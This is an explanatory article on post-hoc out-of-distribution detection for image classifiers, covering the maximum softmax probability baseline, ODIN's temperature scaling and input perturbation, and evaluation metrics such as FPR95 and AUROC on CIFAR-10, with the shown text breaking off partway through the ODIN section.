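# Out-of-distribution detection scores for image classifiers: ODIN, the energy score and their comparison on CIFAR-10

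## Unfamiliar images, CIFAR-10 and how a detector is graded

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. For an image classifier, the usual case is a picture that shows none of its classes, such as a photograph of an apple given to a network whose only classes are animals and vehicles. In 2017 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel published a simple baseline that treats high confidence from the classifier as a sign that a picture is familiar. ODIN followed in the same year and the energy score in 2020. All three methods compute a number from a trained classifier without retraining it, so researchers call them post-hoc. Much of the early testing used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and in the first published results ODIN's advantage over the baseline was far larger on one network than on another.

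### Why every picture gets a label

A classifier with ten classes has ten outputs, and none of them stands for "something else". This design assumes that every test image comes from the same source as the training data, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) call the closed-world assumption in *OpenOOD*, a benchmark and code library for OOD detection. When the assumption fails, the output still looks normal because of how the last steps of the computation work.

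The network first turns a picture into a feature vector h, the activations of the last layer before the class outputs. A final linear layer multiplies h by a matrix of weights W and adds a constant b for each class. The result is the vector of logits, z = Wh + b, with one raw number per class, of any size and either sign. The softmax function then turns the logits of K classes into probabilities:

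$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

For any picture, the probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. Unless there is an exact tie, one class has the highest probability.

For example, a three-class network might output the logits A = (6, 0, −6) for a familiar image and B = (4, −2, −2) for an OOD image. For A, the exponentials are about 403.4, 1 and 0.002, so the first class gets a probability of 99.75%. For B, they are about 54.6, 0.14 and 0.14, so the first class gets 99.51%. The network gives both images the same label with near certainty, although their largest logits, 6 and 4, differ considerably.

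A network can confidently label a strange picture because training did not require it to learn what sets such pictures apart from the classes it knows. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs. Training rewards features that separate cats from dogs, but not features that separate both from airplanes. If an airplane happens to share a feature that the classifier uses to identify cats, the classifier may confidently label it a cat. They also trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, on only three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and tested it on dogs. The feature vectors of cats and dogs overlapped heavily. A score based on distances between feature vectors ranked a familiar picture above a dog only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

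Li and colleagues conclude that the whole enterprise is misspecified. A score of this kind measures whether the features are unusual, or whether the probability is spread over several classes, and neither is the same as coming from another source. An ambiguous but familiar picture gets low confidence, while an OOD picture may get high confidence. Scores computed from the logits also have the problem of overlapping features, since the logits are a function of the feature vector. How much this harms detection depends on the pictures. The test with dogs left cats in the training data and took dogs out, which is close to the worst case. A network that has learned all ten classes has had to separate cats from dogs, and a house number has less in common with either animal than they have with each other. Li and colleagues grant that post-hoc scores sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. Whether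 a given score works on a given network therefore has to be measured and can't be deduced from the score's definition.

### What a score and a threshold add

A post-hoc detector decides whether to accept the classifier's label for a picture x. It computes a score s(x) and compares it with a threshold λ. If s(x) is above λ, the detector treats the picture as familiar and keeps the label. Otherwise it flags the picture as OOD, and the application might pass it to a person or discard it. A higher score means a more familiar picture, so scores defined in the opposite direction are negated.

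The network's weights don't change, so every accepted image keeps the label it would have had without the detector. Yang and colleagues add that this approach avoids repeating an expensive training run and that the same score applies to many architectures and training methods.

Some familiar pictures also fall below the threshold. An operator can control how many without any OOD pictures, by scoring a batch of familiar images and setting λ so that, for instance, 95% of them pass. The operator can't control how many OOD pictures pass in the same way, because their scores depend on which pictures turn up.

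### The images

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 color photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023) lists these classes and uses CIFAR-10 as a test bed before turning to ships and buoys. With three color values per pixel, each picture has only 3,072 numbers, so experiments take little compute, which partly explains the dataset's popularity.

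In a detection experiment, the network learns from the 50,000 training images, and the test images serve as the familiar inputs. The OOD images come from other collections. Near-OOD sets such as CIFAR-100 contain everyday objects from other classes in a similar style, while far-OOD sets contain images such as digits or textures. Some experimenters also set aside a few familiar images for tuning. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, the successor to the 2022 benchmark, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) reserve 1,000 of the 10,000 test images for this and grade detectors on the other 9,000.

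An image is OOD if its class is not one of the training classes. Zhang and colleagues point out that a blurry dog is still a dog, so a classifier should label it correctly and a detector should accept it. An image set from another source can also contain pictures of the training classes by accident, and a detector that correctly accepts a cat from that set is then marked wrong. *OpenOOD* removed more than 1,200 such pictures from a single OOD set.

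### The networks

Two families of convolutional network recur in the CIFAR-10 experiments. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input and produces one grid of numbers, called a channel, per filter. Near the end, networks in both families average the values in each channel. These averages form the feature vector, so its length is the number of channels at that point.

*Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu et al., 2016) introduced DenseNet, in which the layers form blocks and each layer receives the stacked channels of all earlier layers in its block. Each layer adds k new channels to the stack, where k is called the growth rate. The relevant variant here is DenseNet-BC with depth 100 and growth rate 12. The B stands for bottleneck, a 1×1 convolution before each 3×3 convolution that limits how many channels the larger filters must process. The C stands for compression,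 which means that a transition layer between consecutive blocks halves the number of channels.

The depth of 100 counts one opening convolution, 96 convolutions in three blocks, two transitions and the final linear layer. The bottleneck puts the 96 convolutions in pairs, 16 to a block, which is the same figure that *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (2018) gives for this network. The opening convolution yields 24 channels, and each pair adds 12. The first block therefore adds 16 × 12 = 192 channels, for a total of 216, which the transition halves to 108. The second block raises this to 300, the next transition halves it to 150, and the third block raises it to 342, which is the length of the feature vector.

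Each block in a residual network computes a correction F(x) to its input x and passes on the sum x + F(x), so the number of channels does not grow with every layer as it does in a DenseNet. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, made such networks shallower and much wider than was then usual. WRN-n-k has n convolutional layers and a widening factor k, which is unrelated to DenseNet's growth rate. The blocks form three groups with 16k, 32k and 64k channels, so the feature vector has 64k entries, which is 640 for WRN-28-10, 256 for WRN-40-4 and 128 for WRN-40-2. The depth n is six times the number of blocks per group, plus four, as *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (2019) explains, so WRN-28-10 has four blocks in each group and the two 40-layer networks have six.

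| Network | Layers connect by | Feature vector | Parameters | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-BC (100, 12) | stacking | 342 | 0.8 million | 4.51% |
| WRN-28-10 | addition | 640 | 36.5 million | 4.17% |
| WRN-40-4 | addition | 256 | 8.9 million | 4.97% |
| WRN-40-2 | addition | 128 | 2.2 million | 5.33% |

The parameter counts and error rates come from the two architecture papers. WRN-28-10 has about 45 times as many parameters as the DenseNet but is only slightly more accurate. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) trained their own copies of both networks for their ODIN paper, *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. The gap in error between these copies was slightly larger, with 4.81% for the DenseNet and 3.71% for WRN-28-10.

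Later papers often report CIFAR-10 results for a "DenseNet-101", a name *AdaSCALE* (2025) still uses. In at least one influential case, this is the same architecture under another name. *DICE* (2021) gives its DenseNet-101 a feature vector of length 342, which matches the sum above. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) describes its DenseNet-101 as having depth 100 and growth rate 12. This also fits but is weaker evidence, because Huang and colleagues also built a plain DenseNet with the same depth and growth rate. That version, without bottleneck and compression, has 7 million parameters, and by the same arithmetic its feature vector would have 1,168 entries. Even where the architecture matches, each group trained its own copy, so results are likely to differ slightly between papers.

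DenseNet-121, however, is a different network. Huang and colleagues designed it for the much larger photographs in ImageNet, with four blocks and a growth rate of 32, which gives 1,024 features. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) tested ODIN and the baseline on CIFAR-10 with DenseNet-121, so its figures do not belong in the same column as those for DenseNet-BC.

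### FPR95 and detection error

Researchers usually grade detection as a yes-or-no test. Liang and colleagues count familiar images as the positive class, so the true positive rate is the share of familiar images that the detector accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of OOD images that it accepts. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, and a lower value is better.

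Suppose a detector scores 20 familiar images and 10 OOD images. For 95% of the familiar images (19 of 20) to pass, the threshold must be just below the 19th highest familiar score. If 3 of the 10 OOD images also score above the threshold, FPR95 is 3/10, or 30%.

Liang and colleagues define detection error as the chance of a mistake at the same threshold when both kinds of image are equally common. Here it is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%. It can be calculated from FPR95 alone, and even a perfect detector scores 2.5%, because the threshold always rejects one familiar image in twenty. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) instead defines detection error as the smallest error over all thresholds, which can be lower for the same scores. The Python library `detectors` weights the two kinds of mistake by a class ratio that the user supplies. With the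 example's ratio of 20 familiar to 10 unfamiliar images, the result would be 4 mistakes in 30, or 13.3%.

### AUROC

FPR95 measures a detector at one threshold, whereas AUROC summarizes its performance across all thresholds. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUROC is the area under it. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image. For example, if the familiar images score 9, 7 and 4 and the OOD images score 5 and 2, the familiar image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

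A useless score gets an AUROC of 50%. A result well below that means the score tends to rank in-distribution and OOD images in the wrong order, which can point to a fault in the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examined a benchmark whose OOD set included a class from the training data. AUROC was 32.6% and rose to 91.1% under a protocol that corrected for the overlap.

AUROC tends to make a detector look better than FPR95 does. When Liang and colleagues ran the 2017 baseline on their DenseNet, with patches cut from larger photographs as the OOD images, AUROC was 95.3% and FPR95 was 34.7%. In most random pairs of one familiar and one OOD image, the familiar image scored higher, but about a third of the OOD images still scored higher than the lowest-scoring 5% of familiar ones.

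### AUPR and the share of OOD images

AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is another name for the true positive rate. Precision is the share of images the detector assigns to the positive class that actually belong to it. Papers often report both AUPR-In, which treats familiar images as positive, and AUPR-Out, which treats OOD images as positive.

Precision depends on how many familiar and OOD images the experimenter included, because it mixes counts from both groups. Suppose a threshold accepts 95% of familiar images and 30% of OOD images. With 10,000 of each, the detector accepts 9,500 familiar and 3,000 OOD images, so its precision is 76%. With only 1,000 OOD images, it accepts 300 of them and precision rises to 97%, although the network, score and threshold are the same. Precision shifts in this way at every point of the precision-recall curve, so the area under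 it changes too. An uninformative score has an AUPR-In of about 50% in the first test and 91% in the second. AUROC does not change, as Becktor and colleagues note, because each of its two rates is computed from one group alone.

FPR95 also doesn't depend on the mix, so it is easy to misread as a forecast of how a detector would perform in use. If a detector with an FPR95 of 33% receives 10,000 pictures, of which 100 (1%) are OOD, it flags 67 of the OOD pictures and 5% of the 9,900 familiar ones, which is 495. Of these 562 alarms, 88% are false. Even an FPR95 of zero would hardly help, because the 95% convention fixes the number of false alarms in advance, and there would be 100 correct alarms against the same 495 false ones. For at least half of the alarms to be correct while the detector still catches 67 OOD pictures, it could reject no more than 67 familiar ones, or 0.7%. CIFAR-10 experiments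 mostly hide this problem because they use OOD sets about as large as the familiar test set.

### Which class counts as positive

Everything above takes familiar images as the positive class. Yang and colleagues did the same in the first *OpenOOD*, and *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) calls this the conventional framework. Zhang and colleagues reversed this in version 1.5. They argue that anomalies are conventionally the positive class in machine learning, so they treat OOD images as positive, and their score rises as an image becomes less familiar.

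The reversal changes what FPR95 means. The detector must now reject at least 95% of the OOD images, and the false positives are the familiar images it rejects along with them. In the example with 20 familiar and 10 OOD images, it must reject all ten OOD images, because nine would be only 90%. If the highest-scoring OOD image scores above 8 of the familiar ones, the detector must reject those 8 as well, and FPR95 is 8/20, or 40%. The older definition gave 30% for the same scores.

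The two numbers agree when the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, but they can differ widely when one group's scores are more spread out. If familiar scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and OOD scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, the older FPR95 is about 25% and the reversed one about 61%. AUROC is 91% under either convention, because swapping the classes and changing the sign of the score doesn't change which pairs are ranked correctly.

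An operator can set the older threshold from familiar images alone, but setting the reversed one requires a sample of the OOD images the system will meet. The reversed figure is still useful because it measures how many familiar images the detector would reject in order to catch nearly all the OOD ones.

Becktor and colleagues call the two versions FPR95-ID and FPR95-OOD, and complain that papers cite one another while switching between them without saying so. By their account, the 2020 energy-score paper counts familiar images as positive, while a paper by Hendrycks's group on training with outlier images counts OOD images as positive. Software differs too. The *General Information* page of PyTorch-OOD, another code library, prescribes scores that rise with unfamiliarity, and the library's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* page appears to compute FPR95 with OOD images as positive.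 An FPR95 from *OpenOOD v1.5* is therefore not comparable to one from the ODIN paper, even for the same network and the same images. AUROC is safer for comparing results that use different conventions.

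## Maximum softmax probability, the 2017 baseline

The simplest post-hoc score is a number the classifier computes anyway. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) of a picture x is the probability of its top class:

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max(p_1, p_2, \dots, p_K)$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, which had its conference publication in 2017. Their premise is that correctly classified familiar images tend to get a higher MSP than misclassified or OOD images. This premise concerns only how images rank, and they warned that softmax probabilities are a poor direct measure of confidence. Labels with an MSP of 90% need not be right 90% of the time.

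*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) had already found that thresholding the softmax helped somewhat with unknown classes but did not stop "fooling images", artificial pictures built to draw a confident label. Hendrycks and Gimpel added a standard way to test the idea. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with turning existing datasets into OOD sets that anyone could use.

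### What the softmax discards

For the earlier example vectors, A = (6, 0, −6) and B = (4, −2, −2), MSP is 0.9975 and 0.9951. The score ranks the familiar image A above the OOD image B, but only by 0.0024, and A's higher top logit has nothing to do with it. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by e^c. The factor cancels in the softmax, so the probabilities stay the same. If k is the top class, MSP depends only on how far the other logits lie below z_k:

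$$\text{MSP}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \neq k} e^{-(z_k - z_i)}}$$

In both vectors the second logit lies 6 below the first. The whole difference in MSP comes from the third logit, which lies 12 below the first in A and 6 below in B. Subtracting 2 from every logit of A gives (4, −2, −8), which has the same top logit as B and still has an MSP of 0.9975. MSP therefore ignores the overall height of the logits, which the energy score can use if it carries information about familiarity.

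Scores this close to 1 can also be rounded to exactly 1. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) note in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that this sometimes happens for both familiar and OOD images, so MSP cannot separate them. The problem did not arise in their own tests with a ResNet-18.

### The first experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained one WRN-40-4 on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-100. Their OOD images were scene photographs from the SUN dataset and random Gaussian noise. They also tested how well MSP detects misclassifications by comparing its values for correctly and incorrectly classified in-distribution test images.

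| Training set | Images to detect | AUROC | Their mean MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | the network's own errors | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | the network's own errors | 87% | 66% |

MSP ranked images well even though the probabilities were far too high. The CIFAR-100 network gave pure noise an average top probability of 77%, despite having 100 classes. Errors were harder to isolate than their AUROC suggests, because only 5% of the CIFAR-10 test images were errors. With errors as the positive class, AUPR was 43%, compared with 5% for random guessing. A low MSP also doesn't show whether the network has misclassified an image from a class it knows, such as a cat, or received an out-of-distribution image, such as a kitchen.

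The score did worse when the unfamiliar data resembled the training data. In one language experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to tag parts of speech in newspaper text. AUROC was 80% for words from tweets but only 61% for words from blogs, which are closer in style to newspapers. They also beat MSP by adding a component that learns to reconstruct the input and classify it as normal or abnormal. This raised the average AUROC on handwritten digits from 93% to 100%, but the added component requires extra training, so the method is not a post-hoc score.

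Hendrycks and Gimpel reported AUROC and AUPR but not FPR95. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, reported FPR95 for an ordinarily trained residual network with a CIFAR-10 test error of 8.87%. Mean MSP was 94.9% on familiar test images and between 73.8% and 80.0% on four collections of OOD photographs, so the premise held on average. However, FPR95 ranged from 66.7% on classroom scenes to 78.3% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The network's mistakes help to explain these high rates. It mislabels 8.87% of familiar images, so a threshold that rejects only 5% of familiar images must accept at least 44% of the errors. Since errors tend to have a low MSP, the threshold must also be low, and many OOD images pass it.

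### Arbitrarily high confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues also proved that the premise must fail for some inputs. Their theorem applies to networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. The other layers may be fully connected, convolutional or residual, with average or max pooling. The theorem therefore covers the usual wide residual networks, and it also covers DenseNet because stacking channels is a linear operation.

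A network of this kind is piecewise affine. It divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region the logits are an affine function of the input, z = Vx + a, where the matrix V and the vector a depend on the region. The theorem assumes that no region's V has two identical rows. Then, for almost any input x, the confidence in some class approaches 100% as x is multiplied by a growing factor α.

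The proof follows the ray from the origin through x:

1. A straight line that leaves a convex region can't enter it again. There are finitely many regions, so beyond some value of α the ray stays in one region forever.
2. In that region the logit of class i is α(v_i · x) + a_i, where v_i is row i of V. Each logit is therefore a straight line in α with slope v_i · x.
3. Because no two rows are identical, one slope is strictly larger than the others for almost any x. The gap between the top logit and each other logit then grows without limit.
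4. Each exponential in the gap formula for MSP shrinks to zero, and MSP approaches 1.

For example, with two classes, slopes of 0.5 and 0.2, and equal constants, the logit gap is 0.3α, so MSP is 95.3% at α = 10 and 99.99% at α = 30. Dividing the logits by a temperature slows the growth of MSP but doesn't change its limit. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose outputs fade with distance from the training points, instead give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

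In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) extended the result to other measures of uncertainty, such as the entropy of the probabilities, and to groups of networks whose predictions are averaged. They let a single input value grow rather than the whole input. Under a similar condition on V, the measured uncertainty settles at a fixed level instead of rising as the input moves away from the data.

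The theorem needs inputs of unlimited size, but color values in an image lie between 0 and 1, so a picture multiplied by a large enough α is no longer a valid image. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this and tested its effect by multiplying uniform random noise by increasing factors until their CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 8.1. When they then clipped the results to the valid range, 99.9% of them still had an MSP above 95%. The clipped pictures are valid images but very odd ones, since at a factor of 8.1 clipping turns about two pixels in three pure white.

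Pearce and colleagues object that scaling an input is a poor model of unfamiliarity. A handwritten 7 is still a 7 when it is made brighter, whereas the OOD images in benchmarks show different content with ordinary pixel values. The theorem shows that MSP alone can't guarantee detection of OOD inputs, but it doesn't predict the score for a benchmark image such as a photograph of a house number.

### The 2025 objection

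Li and colleagues object that uncertainty about an image's label is not evidence of where the image came from. This objection applies to ordinary photographs. They tested it on ambiguous in-distribution images and on OOD images that the classifier labeled confidently.

A familiar picture containing two known objects might have logits of (6, 6, −6), which give an MSP just under 50%. The OOD image B has an MSP of 99.5%, so no MSP threshold can accept the familiar picture and reject B. Li and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using images that human annotators had given several valid labels. The OOD images came from new classes that Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) assembled in *ImageNet-OOD*. Scores based on the logits separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%.

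Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on only the automobiles and trucks in CIFAR-10. It labeled many dogs as trucks, and the MSP values of dogs overlapped entirely with those of real trucks. Larger networks had the same problem. On striped patterns from a texture collection, every logit-based score they tried did about as well as chance. Across 14 networks trained or adapted for ImageNet and three OOD sets, MSP's FPR95 averaged 66.5%. The largest network, pretrained on internet-scale data, still accepted 45% to 56% of the OOD images as in-distribution, depending on the set.

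Scores based on distances between feature vectors have a related problem. To estimate the best that any such score could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images, though a real detector has no OOD examples to train on. Even this classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD with the largest network. Practical distance scores did worse because they give weight to features that don't help. The useful features also changed with the OOD set, so features selected for one set could harm detection on another.

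Li and colleagues reject several proposed remedies on similar grounds. One is to measure uncertainty about the network's weights instead of its labels. That uncertainty would vanish with unlimited training data, but OOD images would still exist. Another is to add an "unseen" class during training. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unseen class. It recognized bottles and cans as unseen but failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

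### What defenders can reply

Softmax confidence can be a useful sign of whether an image comes from the training distribution, although it does not measure this directly. Pearce and colleagues point out that it reaches an AUROC of 75% to 99% in published tests, well above chance, and give two reasons for this.

The first is the arrangement of the classes in the last layer. Training tends to produce weight vectors of similar length, spread evenly in direction, with about 96 degrees between them for ten classes. This leaves a large region between the classes where confidence is low. Pearce and colleagues tested the effect on a small network that distinguished three handwritten digits, using pictures of clothing as the OOD set. They fixed the last layer's weights in various arrangements and trained the rest of the network. Accuracy was always about 99.5%, but AUROC was high only when the last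 layer's weights were evenly spread or trained as usual.

The second reason is that a deep network filters its input for features that distinguish the known classes. An unrelated picture usually contains few of them, so its feature vector is shorter or doesn't point in any class's direction. If the constants b are near zero, halving the length of the feature vector halves every logit. This would turn A into (3, 0, −3) and lower its MSP from 99.75% to 95.0%. To check the filtering effect, Pearce and colleagues fed about 100 million random black-and-white patterns to a network trained on tiny handwritten digits. The patterns with the highest confidence all had digit-like features.

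By the same explanation, the score should fail to reject unknown images that have familiar features along with some unexpected ones, like the dogs that LeNet-5 labeled as trucks. *COSTARR* (2025) describes a "familiarity hypothesis" from earlier work, which holds that scores based on logits reject an unknown image only when it lacks familiar features.

Pearce and colleagues also measured how much such overlap impairs detection. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used digits, clothing, house numbers and CIFAR-100 as OOD sets. MSP had an average AUROC of 85.4%, and a score based on the estimated density of familiar feature vectors reached 89.3%. They attribute the 10.7 points between the density score and 100% to OOD images whose features coincide with those of familiar ones. (Their table lists 0.7, which is inconsistent with its averages.) They agree with Li and colleagues about the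 main cause of failure but find that, despite it, familiar images still mostly rank above OOD ones. Their evidence comes mostly from unrelated image sets with few ambiguous pictures, and they caution that softmax confidence may work less well elsewhere.

Faulty benchmarks can exaggerate the failures but explain few of them. *Decodable but Not Detectable* describes one faulty test, which included a training class among the OOD images. The paper checked 24 standard dataset pairs for signs of this fault and found them only with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. It attributes those signs to the difficulty of the pair. In 19 settings without the fault, a classifier that had seen labeled OOD examples did far better than detectors that had not.

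On the CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues, the usual MSP threshold flagged 5% of familiar images and 21.7% of house numbers. House numbers were therefore about four times as likely to be flagged, so a low MSP is real but modest evidence that an image is OOD. Passing the threshold is much weaker evidence that an image is familiar, since 95% of familiar images and 78.3% of house numbers passed. On the striped textures, even a flag would provide almost no evidence. Practical advice has nevertheless changed little. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, an introductory text from November 2026, still recommends the model's uncertainty as the first choice for OOD detection and lists the maximum class probability as one way to score it.

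Another defense of MSP changes the goal of detection. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky call OOD detection ill-defined and distinguish detecting new classes from detecting failures. If the aim is to avoid acting on wrong labels, flagging an ambiguous image of a known class may be the right decision, and Hendrycks and Gimpel's results on misclassified images count in MSP's favor. *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* likewise favors using detectors to check a system in operation rather than to recognize new classes. This defense answers only half of the objection, because a dog confidently labeled as a truck is a failure under either goal.

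## How ODIN works: temperature and a small change to the image

Like MSP, ODIN (Out-of-DIstribution detector for Neural networks) scores an image by the probability of its top class. Liang and colleagues divide the logits by a large temperature, which changes how much each gap between logits affects the score. They also shift every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the network's confidence. This makes the score depend on how strongly the network reacts to a small change in the image, which MSP doesn't use.

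### The algorithm

Let k be the top class of a picture x, and let z₁ to z_K be its logits. The probability of the top class at temperature T is

$$S(x;T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + e^{z_2/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

At T = 1 this is MSP. ODIN then works as follows:

1. Run the picture through the network, note the top class k and compute S(x;T).
2. Work backward through the network to find the gradient of log S(x;T) with respect to the pixels. This gradient has one entry per color value, which gives the rate at which the log probability changes with that value.
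3. Move every color value by the same small amount ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x \log S(x;T))$$

4. Run the changed picture through the network and compute its top-class probability S(x̃;T). This is the ODIN score.
5. Accept the picture as familiar if the score is above the threshold.

The label still comes from the original image. Liang and colleagues took the sign step from work on adversarial examples, where an attacker lowers the probability of the correct label until the network makes a mistake. ODIN steps in the opposite direction, raising the probability of the class the network already ranks highest, so it doesn't need the correct label. It does this for both familiar and OOD images.

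The change is tiny. In the published code, *ODIN*, ε refers to color values between 0 and 1. The usual setting for DenseNet on CIFAR-10 is 0.0014, about a third of one step on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. The code normalizes the network's inputs by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.25, so it enlarges the step to match. Without that correction, the same ε would change the picture only about a quarter as much, so the unit matters to anyone who reuses the number. The default ε in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.odin* is 0.05, well above the largest value Liang and colleagues tried (0.004) in either unit.

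ODIN requires two forward passes and one backward pass per picture, while MSP requires one forward pass. The backward pass computes gradients for the pixels but not for the weights, so it takes about as long as a forward pass, and ODIN takes roughly three times as long as MSP. ODIN also needs the picture itself, so it was the only score in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) that the experimenters could not compute from stored feature vectors.

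### What a large temperature does

In the gap formula for MSP, the temperature divides each gap between the top logit and another logit by T. When T is much larger than these gaps, each exponential is close to the first terms of its Taylor series, e^(−u) ≈ 1 − u + u²/2. Substituting this gives the approximation of Liang and colleagues:

$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{K - \frac{K-1}{T}\,U_1 + \frac{K-1}{2T^2}\,U_2}$$

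Here U₁ is the average gap between the top logit and the other K − 1 logits, and U₂ is the average squared gap:

$$U_1 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq k}(z_k - z_i), \qquad U_2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq k}(z_k - z_i)^2$$

The score rises with U₁ − U₂/(2T). A larger average gap (U₁) raises the score and a larger average squared gap (U₂) lowers it, but the effect of U₂ shrinks as T grows.

Liang and colleagues measured both quantities on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. Familiar images tended to have a larger U₁, as expected if the network is more confident about them. Among images with the same U₁, familiar ones also tended to have a larger U₂. Since U₂ equals U₁² plus the variance of the gaps, their gaps were more uneven. For a photograph of a dog, the logit for cat was close to the logit for dog, while the logit for truck was far below. A patch from an unrelated photograph had one high logit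 and nine similar low ones. The unevenness reflects what the network has learned about dogs, but it lowers the score when T is small.

The example vectors A and B from earlier, plus a third vector C that imitates the dog, show the effect:

| Logits | U₁ | U₂ | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (6, 0, −6), familiar | 9 | 90 | 0.9975 | 0.33534 |
| B = (4, −2, −2), OOD | 6 | 36 | 0.9951 | 0.33467 |
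| C = (6, 4, −10), familiar | 9 | 130 | 0.8808 | 0.33533 |

MSP ranks C well below the OOD image B because C's top two classes have similar scores. Above a temperature of about 7, the order reverses, and C scores almost the same as A at T = 1000.

At T = 1000 the scores of A and B differ by only 0.00067, compared with 0.0024 at T = 1. The smaller gap is still enough to rank them, because the temperature compresses all differences by nearly the same factor. The top logit is 6 above the mean logit in A and 4 above it in B, so the gap is about (6 − 4)/(3 × 1000) = 0.00067. A threshold of 0.335 separates the two scores, and FPR95 and AUROC depend only on the order of the scores. Rounding doesn't erase the gap, because neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers near one third are about 0.00000003 apart, and more than 20,000 of them fit between the two scores.

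But the score is no longer a usable probability. With ten classes, an image whose top logit is 10 above the mean gets a score of about 10.1%, however sure the network is. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* contrasts this with calibration, which uses a much milder temperature to make confidence match accuracy on familiar images. In effect, a large T returns the score to the logits, which the energy score also uses. Like MSP, ODIN's score doesn't change when a constant is added to every logit.

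Raising T helps less and less as T grows. For A, the penalty U₂/(2T) is 0.45 at T = 100 and 0.045 at T = 1000, both small compared with a U₁ of 9. Liang and colleagues proved that without the perturbation, T(K − 1/S) tends to (K − 1)U₁ as T grows. The ranking therefore approaches the ranking by U₁ alone, and the detection error approaches a constant. On their CIFAR-10 networks, performance barely changed once T exceeded 100.

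### What the change to the pixels adds

The logarithm of the score shows how the perturbation combines with the temperature. By definition, log S(x;T) is z_k/T minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials. For large T, that sum is approximately K(1 + z̄/T), where z̄ is the mean logit, and its logarithm is approximately log K + z̄/T. Writing D(x) = z_k − z̄ for the height of the top logit above the mean gives

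$$\log S(x;T) \approx -\log K + \frac{D(x)}{T}$$

D equals U₁ times the fixed factor (K − 1)/K. D is 6 for A and 4 for B.

The perturbation moves each color value by ε in the direction that increases log S. Each value therefore adds ε times the absolute size of its gradient entry, and together they add ε times the sum of these absolute sizes, which is called the L1 norm of the gradient. The gradient of log S is approximately the gradient of D divided by T. To first order, the ODIN score is therefore

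$$\log S(\tilde{x};T) \approx -\log K + \frac{1}{T}\Big[D(x) + \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x D(x) \rVert_1\Big]$$

The constant and the factor 1/T are the same for every image, so the bracket alone determines the ranking. The bracket is the height of the top logit plus the network's sensitivity, weighted by ε. If a familiar image and an OOD image both have D = 5, temperature alone cannot tell them apart. But if the L1 norms of their gradients are 2,000 and 500, then at ε = 0.0014 the bracket is 7.8 for the familiar image and 5.7 for the OOD one.

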